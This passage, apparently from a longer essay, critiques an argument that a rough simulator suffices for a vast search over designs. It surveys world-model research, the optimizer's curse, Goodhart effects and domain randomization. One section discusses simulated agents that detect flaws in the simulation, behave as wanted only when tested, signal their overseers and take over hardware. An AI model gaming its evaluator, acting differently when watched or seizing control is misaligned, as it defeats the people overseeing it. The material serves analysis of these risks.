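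Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that much of the failure came from how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network a separate, initially random code for each bin. The initial codes contained no information about which bins were close together in space, and the network only partly learned this, so it could not have calculated distances accurately.

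Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, the networks predicted single steps accurately but went wrong over many steps, and simulated planets often fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. A moderate amount of noise gave the best predictions over many steps.

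They then varied how many past positions the network could use. It learned to fit an ellipse when it had the last 100 positions, and to represent the gravitational force when it had only the last two. They checked this by looking for weighted sums of the network's internal numbers that matched the force or the shape of the ellipse. Such sums accounted for about 99.9% of the variation in force when the network had two positions, and about 90% when it had 100.

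The network with the ellipse predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting many points reduces the effect of noise. Choosing between the two by prediction error would therefore mean picking the one that represented the force less well. The reply by Liu and colleagues shows that this kind of network can learn a representation of force, but it doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues, because it used a simpler set of orbits and looked inside the networks instead of training them on new tasks. Liu and colleagues only speculate that the force-based network would do better in unfamiliar situations.

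If Soto's physicists used a learned model for some process, good predictions of past experiments wouldn't be enough, because a candidate machine might use the process in a new way.

### When better prediction helps

Results in a learned simulator sometimes match results in the real world. *ProWorld* (2026) describes a video model for testing robot policies without running them on a real robot. Across 12 combinations of policy and task, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.95. For two other video models, it was 0.33 and 0.67. Many of the tasks took more than half a minute, with the policy reacting to the simulated video throughout.

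Training on recordings of failed attempts brought simulated success rates closer to real ones. For a policy that always fails in reality, a line fitted to the results predicts a simulated success rate of about 18% without those recordings and about 11% with them. A model trained mostly on successes can make every attempt look promising, so it needs examples of failure. The correlation of 0.95 comes from only 12 combinations, and it shows that the simulator can compare policies that people gave it, which is an easier test than searching the simulator for the policy with the highest score.

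Better prediction also helped in the first epoch on PushT, for near goals in TwoRoom, and in the online shop. In the shop, fine-tuned world models had the highest fidelity and utility with all four language models. For Gemma 31B, utility was 0.90 without a world model, 0.60 with one given only instructions, and 0.94 with a fine-tuned one.

The cases where better prediction helped differ from the others mainly in what the researchers measured. The ProWorld tests ran complete tasks, so they included errors that build up over time and errors caused by the policy's own actions. Cheung and He measured the error of single steps on recorded data, which leaves out both. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) warns that small errors can accumulate and ruin control when an agent keeps acting on predicted images. Averaging error over the whole state can also hide the errors that matter,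 as it did in Wang and colleagues' gridworld.

The starting point matters too, because better prediction can't help much once other problems cause most of the failures, as in TwoRoom.

Ashok and colleagues' perfect world model, in which the real environment supplies the predictions, shows how much an agent could still gain from a better model. If the agent does almost as well with its current model, more accuracy can't help it much. In the negotiations, an agent using the Mistral language model already had a utility of 0.95 without any world model, so perfect predictions would add only about 5% to its reward. In the online shop, the Llama agent reached only 0.49 with the fine-tuned model, so perfect predictions would roughly double its reward. This test requires an environment that researchers can run forwards and then reset, which is easy in a text game or a simulation but rarely possible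 with a real robot.

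## How searching over many plans raises the accuracy needed

A world model that is accurate enough to judge one plan can be too inaccurate to choose among a million. Suppose a simulator predicts how much diamond a factory will make, with a typical error of 1 tonne. If one design would make 63 tonnes and another 60, the simulator ranks them correctly about 98% of the time. Now suppose there are a million designs that would each make 60 tonnes, and the errors are independent. The simulator will overrate the most overrated of these by nearly 5 tonnes, so it ranks the 63-tonne design first only about 4% of the time.

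### The optimizer's curse

A plan can get a high predicted score because it is good or because the model overrates it, so a planner that picks the highest score selects for both quality and overestimation. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average, even if every estimate is unbiased before the choice.

Their simplest example has three options, each worth 0. The estimates of these values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

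The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler calculated it as 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. A programming error had made the original figures too low (0.22 and 0.00).

Disappointment does not always mean a loss, because when the three options are equally good, it doesn't matter which one is chosen. The curse causes a loss only when a lucky error puts a worse option above a better one, which happens 27% of the time when the true values are 1 apart.

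How large can the winning error get? Let M be the largest of N normal errors X₁ to X_N, each with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For any positive number t, e^(tM) is one of the terms in the sum e^(tX₁) + … + e^(tX_N), so it can't be larger than the sum. Each term averages e^(t²σ²/2), so e^(tM) averages at most N·e^(t²σ²/2). The exponential curve bends upwards, so e raised to t times the average of M is no larger than the average of e^(tM). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

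average of M ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/σ, which gives

average of M ≤ σ√(2 ln N)

The table applies this to the factories. The last column shows how accurate the simulator must be for the 63-tonne design to keep coming first 98% of the time.

| Number of 60-tonne rivals | Limit on the average largest error, if the typical error is 1 tonne | Typical error allowed |
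|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 tonnes |
| 1,000 | 3.7 tonnes | 0.55 tonnes |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 tonnes | 0.43 tonnes |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37 tonnes | 0.08 tonnes |

The required accuracy rises slowly with the number of rival plans. With a million rivals, the simulator must be about 2.4 times as accurate as with one. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rivals, the number of possible contents of a 125-byte memory, it needs to be only about 13 times as accurate as with one. But this depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare.

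### Shared errors and rare, huge ones

The formula holds whether or not the errors are independent, but it is usually too pessimistic when they are positively correlated, because an error that every design shares doesn't change the ranking. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.99, the part that differs between designs is only a tenth as large as the whole error, so luck can give a design only a tenth of the advantage it could if the errors were independent. Similar designs often share errors, as diamond and lonsdaleite do in energy calculations. An error that only one family of designs shares, such as all those that use one badly modelled process, is dangerous because it can move the whole family up the ranking.

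Rare, huge errors are worse. Suppose a bug in the simulator makes it overrate one design in 10,000 by 1,000 tonnes. An engineer who tests 50 designs has about a 0.5% chance of triggering the bug. A search through a million designs will trigger it about 100 times and pick one of the overrated designs. Making the simulator more accurate for all the other designs would not prevent this.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when choosing plans with higher predicted scores stops yielding better plans. They treat the predicted score as the true score plus an error, and consider only the plans whose predicted score is above a cutoff. As the cutoff rises, the average true score of these plans keeps rising if the errors are independent of the true scores and have light enough tails, meaning that errors become rare very quickly as they get larger. If the errors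 have much heavier tails than the true scores, the average falls back to that of all plans, because an extremely high prediction is then almost always the result of an extreme error. A harder search then ends up no better than a random choice.

A search can still fail when the model's errors have light tails, if the size of the error depends on the plan's quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model is exactly right about every plan except the middling ones, with true scores between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. Among plans with a predicted score of at least 6, the middling ones outnumber those that truly score that high by more than a million to one.

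Kwa and colleagues studied reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers in place of human judges. Most of their samples from two such models looked light-tailed. Yet Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had found in 2023 that optimising hard against small reward models eventually made the answers worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that those models' errors depended on answer quality.

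### Planners that find a model's mistakes

The same thing happens when planners search learned world models. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested three published models, including LeWorldModel, in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* Their main planner, like LeWorldModel's, searches in rounds. They carried out its current plan after every round, which showed whether further search was helping.

In Wall, a task in which an agent has to get through a door into another room, the plan reached the goal in 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept falling. In one case, the model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

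In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plans failed on 14 to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the final plans failed on at most 8% of such problems, and in two of those six they failed on none.

The model's own output barely helped to identify plans that would fail. In Wall, the predicted score told failing plans from successful ones with an accuracy of 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The failing plans' predicted states also looked like real ones. Limiting each action to the range in the training data raised success in Wall to 52% but lowered it from 77% to 70% in TwoRoom.

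Some position labels in the training data for Wall disagreed with the images, and a model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82% success. Tian and colleagues also found a fix that doesn't change the model. They trained a small network to estimate the total movement between two successive predicted states, and the planner penalises any plan whose actions don't add up to that movement. This raised success in Wall from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time in the tasks they tried. The penalty helps because it uses information that the predicted score leaves out.

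### Short rollouts and safe horizons

An older remedy is to keep rollouts short, which gives errors less time to build up. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained simulated robots partly on a learned model's predictions, but started each rollout from a state the robot had actually visited and stopped it after a few steps. For a hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, though single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still reasonably accurate but gave worse results, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from.

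The finished hopping policy earned about as much in the real environment as the model predicted, so it showed little sign of exploiting the model. In the other tasks, the model tended to underestimate the reward. A later method, from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), estimates where the model is reliable and adapts the rollouts accordingly.

This approach needs fresh data from the real environment and a separate estimate of the reward after the last step. Soto's physicists would have neither, because nobody can run the real universe forward a few times to see how much diamond a design makes.

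*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, if a planner can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions, a model that rates some unequal policies as equal must also rank some worse policy above a better one. The only exception is a useless model that rates every policy the same. Otherwise, at some policy, the true and predicted scores rise in different directions, so a small change to the policy can raise the predicted score and lower the true one. The result still holds when the planner considers only nearly optimal policies.

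Such reversals may be too small to matter, so the paper also asks when large ones are impossible. Let δ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities for any state and action, let each step earn between 0 and 1 point, and let ε be the size of reversal that the designer will tolerate. Then no pair of policies exists for which the world prefers one by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε, as long as the planning horizon is at most

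H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If δ is 0.001 and ε is 1 point, the safe horizon is about 33 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 extends it to about 101 steps. A simpler rule, √(ε/δ), gives 32 and 100.

Within this horizon no score is off by more than ε, so the loss is at most 2ε, however many policies the planner compares. But δ is a worst case, so a single badly modelled state raises it as much as a thousand would, and a test on a sample of ordinary states will probably miss that state. An engineer who judges a few plans can rely on the model's typical error, but a planner that searches very widely needs a limit on the model's largest error.

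### Soto's search over every design

Soto's search tries every possible content of a supercomputer's memory. For one terabyte, the formula allows a largest error of more than three million σ. That figure isn't realistic, because the errors would stop following a normal distribution long before reaching that size. But the search will try any memory content that triggers a flaw in the simulator and so adds to the diamond count.

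He accepts much of this. If the simulator's diamond score deviates even slightly from real diamond, he writes, searching so many plans puts that score under heavy adversarial pressure. He adds that the result need not be a universe with little diamond. The strict rules he wants for recognising diamond would keep the search from counting false diamond, but they wouldn't deal with mistakes about machines, energy or travel. Those mistakes can make a design appear to produce far more genuine diamond than it would.

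The search favors designs that the simulator overrates over those it underrates. As Soto concedes, it never selects a design that relies on physics missing from the simulator. But a missing law can also make a design look better than it is. For example, a simulator that left out some form of wear would overrate machines meant to run for a billion years without repair.

In Soto's defense, the adaptable agent that he expects to win could still be an excellent choice even if it discovered and exploited a flaw in the simulator that makes diamond easy to produce. Its score would be too high, but in the real universe it would find that the trick fails and do something else. However, a design built around the flaw from the start could score slightly higher and win, because it wouldn't have to spend time discovering the flaw.

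Soto worries most about agents inside the simulations. A simulated universe detailed enough to test these designs could contain intelligent beings, some of whom might work out that they live in a simulation and try to influence the people running it. When the computer scores designs, each simulation outputs only an amount of diamond. An agent could raise that number to get its universe chosen, but Soto replies that its universe would then contain a lot of diamond, which is what the physicists want.

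This reply assumes that the design would behave in the real universe as it did in the simulated one. But an agent that could detect the simulator's errors could make diamond when it found them and pursue some other goal when it didn't. A more accurate simulator would leave fewer clues, although even a small error might be enough to reveal the simulation.

The earlier search, for a model that matches our universe, is more exposed because physicists examine its results in detail. Soto imagines a simulated universe whose stars spell out a message telling the physicists to stop. The physicists could look at only small parts of each history, or average over many histories, but either would make their work much harder. On a real computer, a program inside a simulation might also take control of the hardware. Soto thinks this would probably happen the first time anyone ran a search this large.

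### Penalising uncertain plans

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the curse is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before the analysis. Suppose designs of some kind usually make about 60 tonnes, with a standard deviation of τ, and the error in a design's predicted output has a standard deviation of σ. If both are normal, the best estimate is

60 + (predicted output − 60) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

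Suppose τ is 3 tonnes. If the model predicts 70 tonnes for a familiar design with an error σ of 1 tonne, the adjusted estimate is 69. If it predicts 80 tonnes for a strange design with a σ of 10 tonnes, the adjusted estimate is about 62, so the familiar design ranks higher. When every design has the same σ, the adjustment removes the disappointment but doesn't change the ranking.

Companies that run many experiments face the same problem when they report the most successful ones. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) report that an adjustment of this type reduced bias more than existing methods did, in simulations and in evaluations at Meta.

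Planners for learned models often use a cruder form of pessimism, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted score. A penalty of twice the standard error would give the familiar design a score of 68 and the strange one 60. MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi and colleagues published in 2020, goes further. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, it alters the model so that any step with a very uncertain outcome leads to a state the agent can never leave.

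However, the planner also rejects unfamiliar plans that would have worked. This drawback would be severe for Soto, because nobody has experience of filling a universe with diamond. With a large enough penalty, the planner would favour a machine that makes a modest amount of diamond on Earth.

Pessimism also fails if the estimate of uncertainty is wrong. One common estimate is the disagreement between several models, but models trained on the same data can make the same mistake, as the three carbon potentials did. A wide search makes this worse because it favours plans that the models all overrate by similar amounts.

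Using a world model cautiously can also be worse than having no world model. Zhu and colleagues tested several rules for using a world model's predictions in language models that call software tools. With Llama 3.1 8B, the agent succeeded in 63% of tasks on average without a world model, 51% when it always used one, and 76% under a pessimistic rule. But on one of the three sets of tasks, the agent succeeded in only 42% of tasks under the pessimistic rule, against 69% without a world model. Zhu and colleagues' own rule, which gathers more evidence about a promising prediction before acting on it, reached 92% on average.

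### Sampling from the good plans

Another approach is to choose at random among the good plans instead of taking the best. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a version of this called quantilization. The designer starts with a base distribution, a way of generating plans that are usually safe, such as imitating people. The quantilizer ranks these plans by predicted score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

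With q at 1%, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one plan in a million triggers a disastrous flaw in the model, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking such a plan. A planner that takes the best of many millions of plans would pick one almost every time. This protection works even if nobody knows what the flaw is.

When the model is right, choosing at random from the top fraction q of plans gives a lower average score than choosing the best plan. If true scores follow a bell curve and the model is perfect, the top 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million is about 4.9 above it. A smaller q narrows this gap but gives less protection against model errors. Kwa and colleagues' result about rising cutoffs applies here too, since they also consider a random choice among the plans above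 a cutoff. If the errors have heavy tails, continually shrinking q eventually makes the chosen plans worse.

Quantilization needs a base distribution in which good plans are fairly common. Random memory contents are unsuitable because almost all of them do nothing. If one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ produced a working diamond maker, q would have to be about that small, and a disastrous plan could become up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times likelier, so the limit would be useless. Physicists could instead use designs that human engineers might propose, but those engineers might never propose a machine that fills the universe with diamond.

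### Stopping at a good enough design

Soto suggests ending the search at the first design that scores above, say, 80% of the physically attainable amount of diamond, which physicists might calculate from limits on volume. He thinks this design would almost certainly be the kind of agent he wants. He would stop there mainly so that the search finds such an agent before it reaches a program that takes over the computer.

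If the score is right, the rule gives up at most a fifth of the attainable diamond. It also removes the small advantage of a design built around a flaw, because an adaptable agent that scores above 80% is as acceptable as a rival that scores slightly higher. The physicists know the attainable maximum, so they can reject any design that scores above 100%, because that score must be wrong.

However, the 80% threshold applies to the predicted score, so a false design can pass as easily as a real one, and the outcome depends on which kind the search reaches first. If one memory content in 10³⁰⁰ is a real diamond maker and one in 10²⁰⁰ triggers a flaw that gives it a passing score, the first design to pass will almost certainly be false. The search could also first reach a program that takes over the computer, so the rule protects the physicists only if successful designs are more common than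 dangerous ones or come earlier in the search. Soto doesn't estimate how common either kind is.

The physicists also have to calculate the attainable maximum correctly. If they overlooked a limit on how far a machine can travel and set the maximum at twice its true value, no real design could score above 50%. The search would then reject every design the simulator scored correctly and stop at the first one it overrated enough.

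## Choosing plans that work in many slightly different worlds

Soto's argument for a rough simulator also depends on how much fine detail a small machine can rely on, and on whether averaging each design's scores over slightly different worlds removes the designs that rely on the wrong details.

### How much detail fits in a small box

Because the box is small, Soto infers that the winning design will rely on only a few facts, which the simulator very probably represents correctly.

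But a design can rely on a fact without storing it. For example, a design might launch an unsteered probe at a carbon-rich planet. The probe arrives only if no gas cloud slows it on the way, but nothing in the design describes the clouds. The search picks this design because the path is clear in the simulator, and if the real path isn't, the probe misses.

The size of the box does limit how closely a search can fit a design to accidents like this. Suppose m independent facts are each as likely to be true as false, and every design works for only one combination of them. Each design then has a 1 in 2ᵐ chance of working. A memory of k bits has 2ᵏ possible contents, so the chance that at least one of them works is at most

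2ᵏ / 2ᵐ = 2ᵏ⁻ᵐ

If m is much larger than k, the search will almost certainly find nothing. Soto is right that no search could fit a design to more than a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. But a one-terabyte memory has 8 trillion bits, enough for trillions of facts. The position of a gas cloud, to one part in a million in each direction, takes only about 60 bits, and one wrong fact can be enough to make a design fail.

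The facts that matter most are probably close to the box. The design starts as the contents of a supercomputer's memory, and it has to gain control of other machines before it can make any diamond. If the simulator is wrong about which machines the design can reach in its first hour, there may be no diamond at all, whereas an error about a distant galaxy may lose only the diamond it would have made there. Soto wants the box to be as big as possible so that the search has more designs to choose from, and he expects overly specific designs to be much larger than the Earth anyway. That expectation is plausible for a design that fixes every later event in advance, but not for one that relies on fifty facts about its first hour.

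A design that relies on only a few facts may still rely on wrong ones, because the optimizer's curse leads the search to favour designs that benefit from the simulator's mistakes.

### Averaging over perturbed worlds

Soto's averaging is meant to remove such designs. Suppose a specialised plan scores 10 if a gas cloud is where the model predicts and 0 otherwise, while a general plan always scores 6. The general plan has the higher average if the cloud is in the predicted place in fewer than 60% of the perturbed worlds.

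The physicists set s by choosing how widely to perturb the model, but the real chance that the cloud is in the right place depends on how accurately they have measured its position. Suppose the specialised plan works if the cloud is within 1 light-year of its predicted position, and the measurement errors follow a bell curve. The plan then has about a 50% chance of working if the typical error is 1.5 light-years, and about a 90% chance if it is 0.6 light-years.

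| Real chance that the cloud is in place | Share of perturbed worlds with the cloud in place | Plan chosen | Average real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | general | 6 |
| 50% | 90% | specialised | 5 |
| 90% | 50% | general | 6 |
| 90% | 90% | specialised | 9 |

In the third row, the physicists measure the cloud better but keep the old, wide perturbations, and they gain nothing. Soto describes this situation when he says that more accuracy barely helps. In the fourth row, they narrow the perturbations to match the new measurement, and the score rises from 6 to 9. So his claim holds only while the perturbations are wider than the model's real error. Making them narrower than the real error, as in the second row, is also a mistake, because the planner then relies on a detail that is wrong half the time.

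Soto's footnote considers the extreme case of a perfectly accurate model, where a fixed mechanism might beat a general agent, just as the specialised plan would score 10 instead of 6. He counts both outcomes as success. That is reasonable for someone who only wants a good enough result, but accuracy is then unimportant mainly because the standard is low, not because of the averaging.

A better defence of his claim adds a third plan, which uses 1 point to send a scout to find the cloud and then follows whichever of the other plans is better. It scores 9 if the cloud is in place and 5 if it isn't. When the chance is 50%, it averages 7 and beats both others. Physicists who knew in advance where the cloud was could skip the scout and average 8, so their perfect knowledge is worth 1 point, the same amount the scout uses. More generally, accuracy about a detail that the machine can check for itself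 is worth at most the resources needed to check it. For a gas cloud that the machine will reach in a million years, those resources are tiny compared with the diamond at stake. This limit doesn't apply when the machine has no time to check, which may be the case in its first hour.

Soto's way of perturbing the model also misses some measurement errors. The worlds that count most have only a few small random changes, which in a whole universe will almost never touch one particular gas cloud. The cloud would stay in place in nearly all these worlds, so the specialised plan would win even if the physicists had measured the cloud badly. By contrast, a small change anywhere in the atmosphere alters the weather everywhere within weeks. His method would therefore remove designs that rely on next month's weather, but not designs that rely on a wrong value for a planet's mass.

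To remove those as well, the physicists would have to vary each quantity by as much as they might be wrong about it. Soto's other average, over all the histories that fit the sensor readings, comes closer to this because it includes every cloud position consistent with the readings. But better readings would narrow that set of histories and so change which design ranks first.

### Robots trained in many simulators

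Robotics engineers use a method much like Soto's, called domain randomization. They train a robot's policy in many versions of a simulator, with different masses, frictions, delays or lighting, and look for the policy with the best average. In the notation of *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, they choose the policy settings θ that maximise

average of J(θ, ξ), with ξ drawn from a distribution p

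where ξ stands for the simulator's settings and J is the total reward the policy earns under them. This is Soto's weighted average with probabilities as the weights.

Jakobi (1997) described an early version in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*. He divided a simulation into the features a behaviour depends on and everything else. He modelled the first group from measurements and varied it a little. He varied the rest at random from trial to trial, so no controller could succeed reliably by depending on it. One of his controllers used a camera to steer a robot towards a triangle and away from a square in very noisy conditions. He reports that controllers that were reliable in simulation were extremely robust in reality. Unlike Soto, he concentrated the variation on the parts of the simulation he had least reason to trust. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations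 and reality* reviews other early studies, which found that transfer worked best when the simulated noise matched real conditions.

The method spread to neural networks in the late 2010s. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues varied the textures, lighting and backgrounds in simulated images. Xue Bin Peng and colleagues varied the simulated physics. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) lists robot hands and fast-moving legged robots among the early successes that needed no training in the real world.

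The earlier control example, in which next x = 1.2x + u + noise and u = −kx, shows the drawbacks and benefits of variation between simulators. If the coefficient is a instead of 1.2, the average cost per step is (1 + k²) / (1 − (a − k)²). Suppose an engineer chooses k to minimise the average cost over two simulators, one with a coefficient above 1.2 and the other equally far below it.

| Coefficients in the simulators | Cost if the real coefficient is 1.2 | Cost if it is 1.5 | Cost if it is 1.8 |
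|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 only | 1.95 | 3.25 | unbounded |
| 0.9 and 1.5 | 2.01 | 2.77 | 7.8 |
| 0.6 and 1.8 | 2.25 | 2.63 | 4.3 |

If the real coefficient is 1.2, designing for narrow variation raises the cost by 3% and designing for wide variation raises it by 15%, because the controller pushes harder than it needs to. If the real coefficient is 1.8, the controller designed for a single simulator lets x grow without limit, while both controllers designed for variation keep it under control. How much variation to use depends on how far the real coefficient might be from 1.2.

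*GzDRL* (2026) shows the same trade-off in a simulated drone that learned to balance a pole. One policy trained with fixed settings, and another trained with masses, inertias and motor delays that varied by up to 10%. Across 1,000 test runs with varied settings, the fixed policy earned an average reward of 440 and the varied one earned 643. The tests were also simulated, so they show robustness to the kind of variation the engineers chose, not to whatever a real drone would meet.

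In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a walking robot controlled its forward speed best when trained with a medium range of settings. Its typical error was 0.35 metres per second with a narrow range, 0.20 with a medium range and 0.27 with a wide one. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly depended on the range. The researchers warn that a very wide range can make a policy too cautious under normal conditions. Similarly, in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025), more variation made racing cars' driving more robust but limited their performance.

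More variation can also help. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested networks that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The researchers varied the background, lighting, table clutter, table height and camera position. Of these, varying the camera position and table height helped most, and varying all five gave the highest success rates on real robots.

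The difference may be that most of these things are visible to a camera. If the table is higher than usual, the network can detect that and reach higher, so it doesn't need a single compromise movement that works for all heights. But a camera doesn't show a motor delay or the weight of a limb before the robot moves. A policy that can't identify such a setting from its own movements has to use actions that are tolerable for every possible value, which makes it cautious. The scout in the gas cloud example has the same effect as the camera.

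Engineers now often measure what they can and vary only what remains uncertain. For precise tasks, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends identifying the important dynamics as accurately as practical, then randomizing the remaining uncertainty. *PIN-WM* (2025), a method for moving objects without grasping them, learns the physical properties of a scene from data and then varies them modestly. According to the paper, sampling every setting uniformly covers far more variation than the real world contains and often produces overcautious policies.

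*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) supports the practice by proving that, with a suitable range of variation, the loss from domain randomization eventually falls as fast as the loss from the certainty-equivalence method that Mania and colleagues studied. A range that never narrowed could not achieve this, because it would keep the 3% or 15% penalty in the table even after the engineer knew the coefficient exactly. Better measurements therefore still reduce the loss when engineers match the variation to their real uncertainty.

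### When a cruder simulator works better

Soto also claims that too much accuracy would be counterproductive. An experiment in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, by Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), seems to support him. They trained four-legged robots to reach a point up to 30 metres away in an unfamiliar building, using a depth camera. The policy chose a speed and direction once a second. In a simple simulator, the robot's body just moved to wherever the command would take it, unless something was in the way. In more detailed simulators, a walking controller turned each command into forces on the joints, and the simulator calculated the robot's motion and its contacts with the ground 240 times a second.

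The researchers then tested the policies on a real robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, with 15 runs for each kind of training. After simple training, the robot reached the goal every time. After detailed training, it succeeded in 40% of runs for one simulator and 67% for another. It also needed about four times as many commands in the worse case, and came too close to obstacles about 41 times per run, compared with 3 after simple training.

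Truong and colleagues give two explanations. First, the simple simulator is much faster. In one comparison, a policy got 500 million practice steps in three days with it, against 50 million in seven days with the detailed one. Second, the policies trained on detailed physics overfitted to it. One policy succeeded in 49.8% of simulated runs in the program it trained in and 22.3% in another program, although both programs use the same physics engine.

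Soto's computer is arbitrarily fast, so speed wouldn't matter to him. Overfitting is closer to his worry, but here the policy overfitted to physics that was detailed and wrong. The manufacturer keeps Spot's built-in walking controller secret, so the detailed simulators had to use a different one. Because the real controller follows commands well, a model in which the robot simply goes where it is told may have been more accurate, despite containing far less detail.

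Spot navigated better when Truong and colleagues made the simple simulator more accurate about a relevant feature, which supports this reading. They took 6,000 measurements of the difference between the speed they commanded and the speed the robot reached, and added random errors of that size to the training. Spot still reached every goal, and its path efficiency (a score that combines success with the directness of the route) rose from about 83% to 89%. The real-world tests covered only five routes in one lobby, and the researchers accept that walking itself, or handling objects with fingers, still needs a detailed simulator.

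*Physical AI* later reported that when policies are trained on a mixture of simulated and real recordings, the best ones can tell the two kinds of recording apart, and a modest visual difference between the two kinds helps. That may be because a policy that can recognise the simulator doesn't have to copy its faulty physics when acting in the real world. This is a way to limit the damage from an inaccurate simulator, so it isn't evidence that a more accurate one would do harm.

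More accurate information can't lower the average score of a planner that handles probabilities correctly and has time to use it, because the planner could always ignore it and choose as before. Extra accuracy can do harm if it slows the simulator down, or if people become more confident than the improvement justifies, as in the second row of the gas cloud table. It could also disappoint someone who wanted a general agent for its own sake. Soto wants as much diamond as possible, and his argument doesn't show that an accurate model would be worse for that goal than a rough one.

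### Wrong laws in every world

All the perturbed worlds in Soto's scheme obey the same laws, so if a law is wrong, it is wrong in all of them. In the simulations of Mercury without general relativity, for example, averaging over more starting positions would not bring a planner any closer to the right answer.

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, call this structural model error. Modellers can't remove it by choosing better numbers, as they can with a parameter error. Frigg and colleagues argue that even the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model (one in which effects aren't proportional to their causes) compromises the probabilities people want to use for decisions.

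Their example is a pond whose fish population changes every week. Let r be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. One forecaster believes that

next r = 4r(1 − r)

but the true law, after some rearranging, is

next r = 4r(1 − r) × [0.98 + 0.08r(1 − r)]

From the same starting value, the two laws never differ by more than 0.005 after one week. Starting from 0.3, the model gives 0.840 after one week and the true law gives 0.837. After four weeks, the values are 0.022 and 0.025. But small errors in this system double each week on average, so by week eight the values are 0.45 and 0.35, and by week ten they are 0.04 and 0.35.

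A forecaster who knows the true law but can't count the fish exactly can make useful forecasts by running the law from many slightly different starting values. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 starting values under both the true law and a slightly wrong one. The two sets of results overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but hardly overlapped after eight, so the forecaster with the wrong law was confident about outcomes that didn't happen. They repeated this test from 2,048 different starting points. The two laws' forecasts agreed in only about a quarter of cases, and in nearly half, the wrong law's forecast was about as bad as in the first test.

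Relying on even the four-week forecasts could lose money. Frigg and colleagues imagined a casino that sets its odds from them, and nine gamblers who each stake a tenth of their money on outcomes whose odds fall within a certain range. The gamblers know no more about the pond than the casino does. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times what they started with. In the repeated simulations, casinos that began with £1 million went bankrupt within about 40 rounds.

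Erica Thompson named this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect. Averaging over starting states deals with the butterfly effect, but Frigg and colleagues see no similar remedy for the hawkmoth effect, which they think is common. A system is structurally stable if every small enough change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its trajectories the same, apart from slight stretching. Mathematicians have shown that many systems lack this property, so Frigg and colleagues want anyone who predicts with a nonlinear model to show that the model has it. Thompson and Smith (2013) add that improving the physics in a complex model may not make its output more accurate.

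Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that lacking structural stability is much less serious than it sounds. A system lacks it if, however small the changes one allows, at least one of them alters the pattern. This doesn't imply that the resulting error is large or that most small changes would have the same effect. They point out that the Solar System isn't structurally stable, yet astronomers predict it very well. The usual definition also doesn't apply to the fish equation, because it requires each state to come from only one earlier state, and in the fish equation 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

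They also argue that a small difference in one-week predictions is not enough to call the two fish laws close. If a law has bounded values, adding a small enough multiple of any other bounded function, however strange, changes its one-step prediction as little as one likes. The models that are close in this sense include some with almost any long-run behaviour, so finding one that goes badly wrong shows little about the mistakes scientists actually make.

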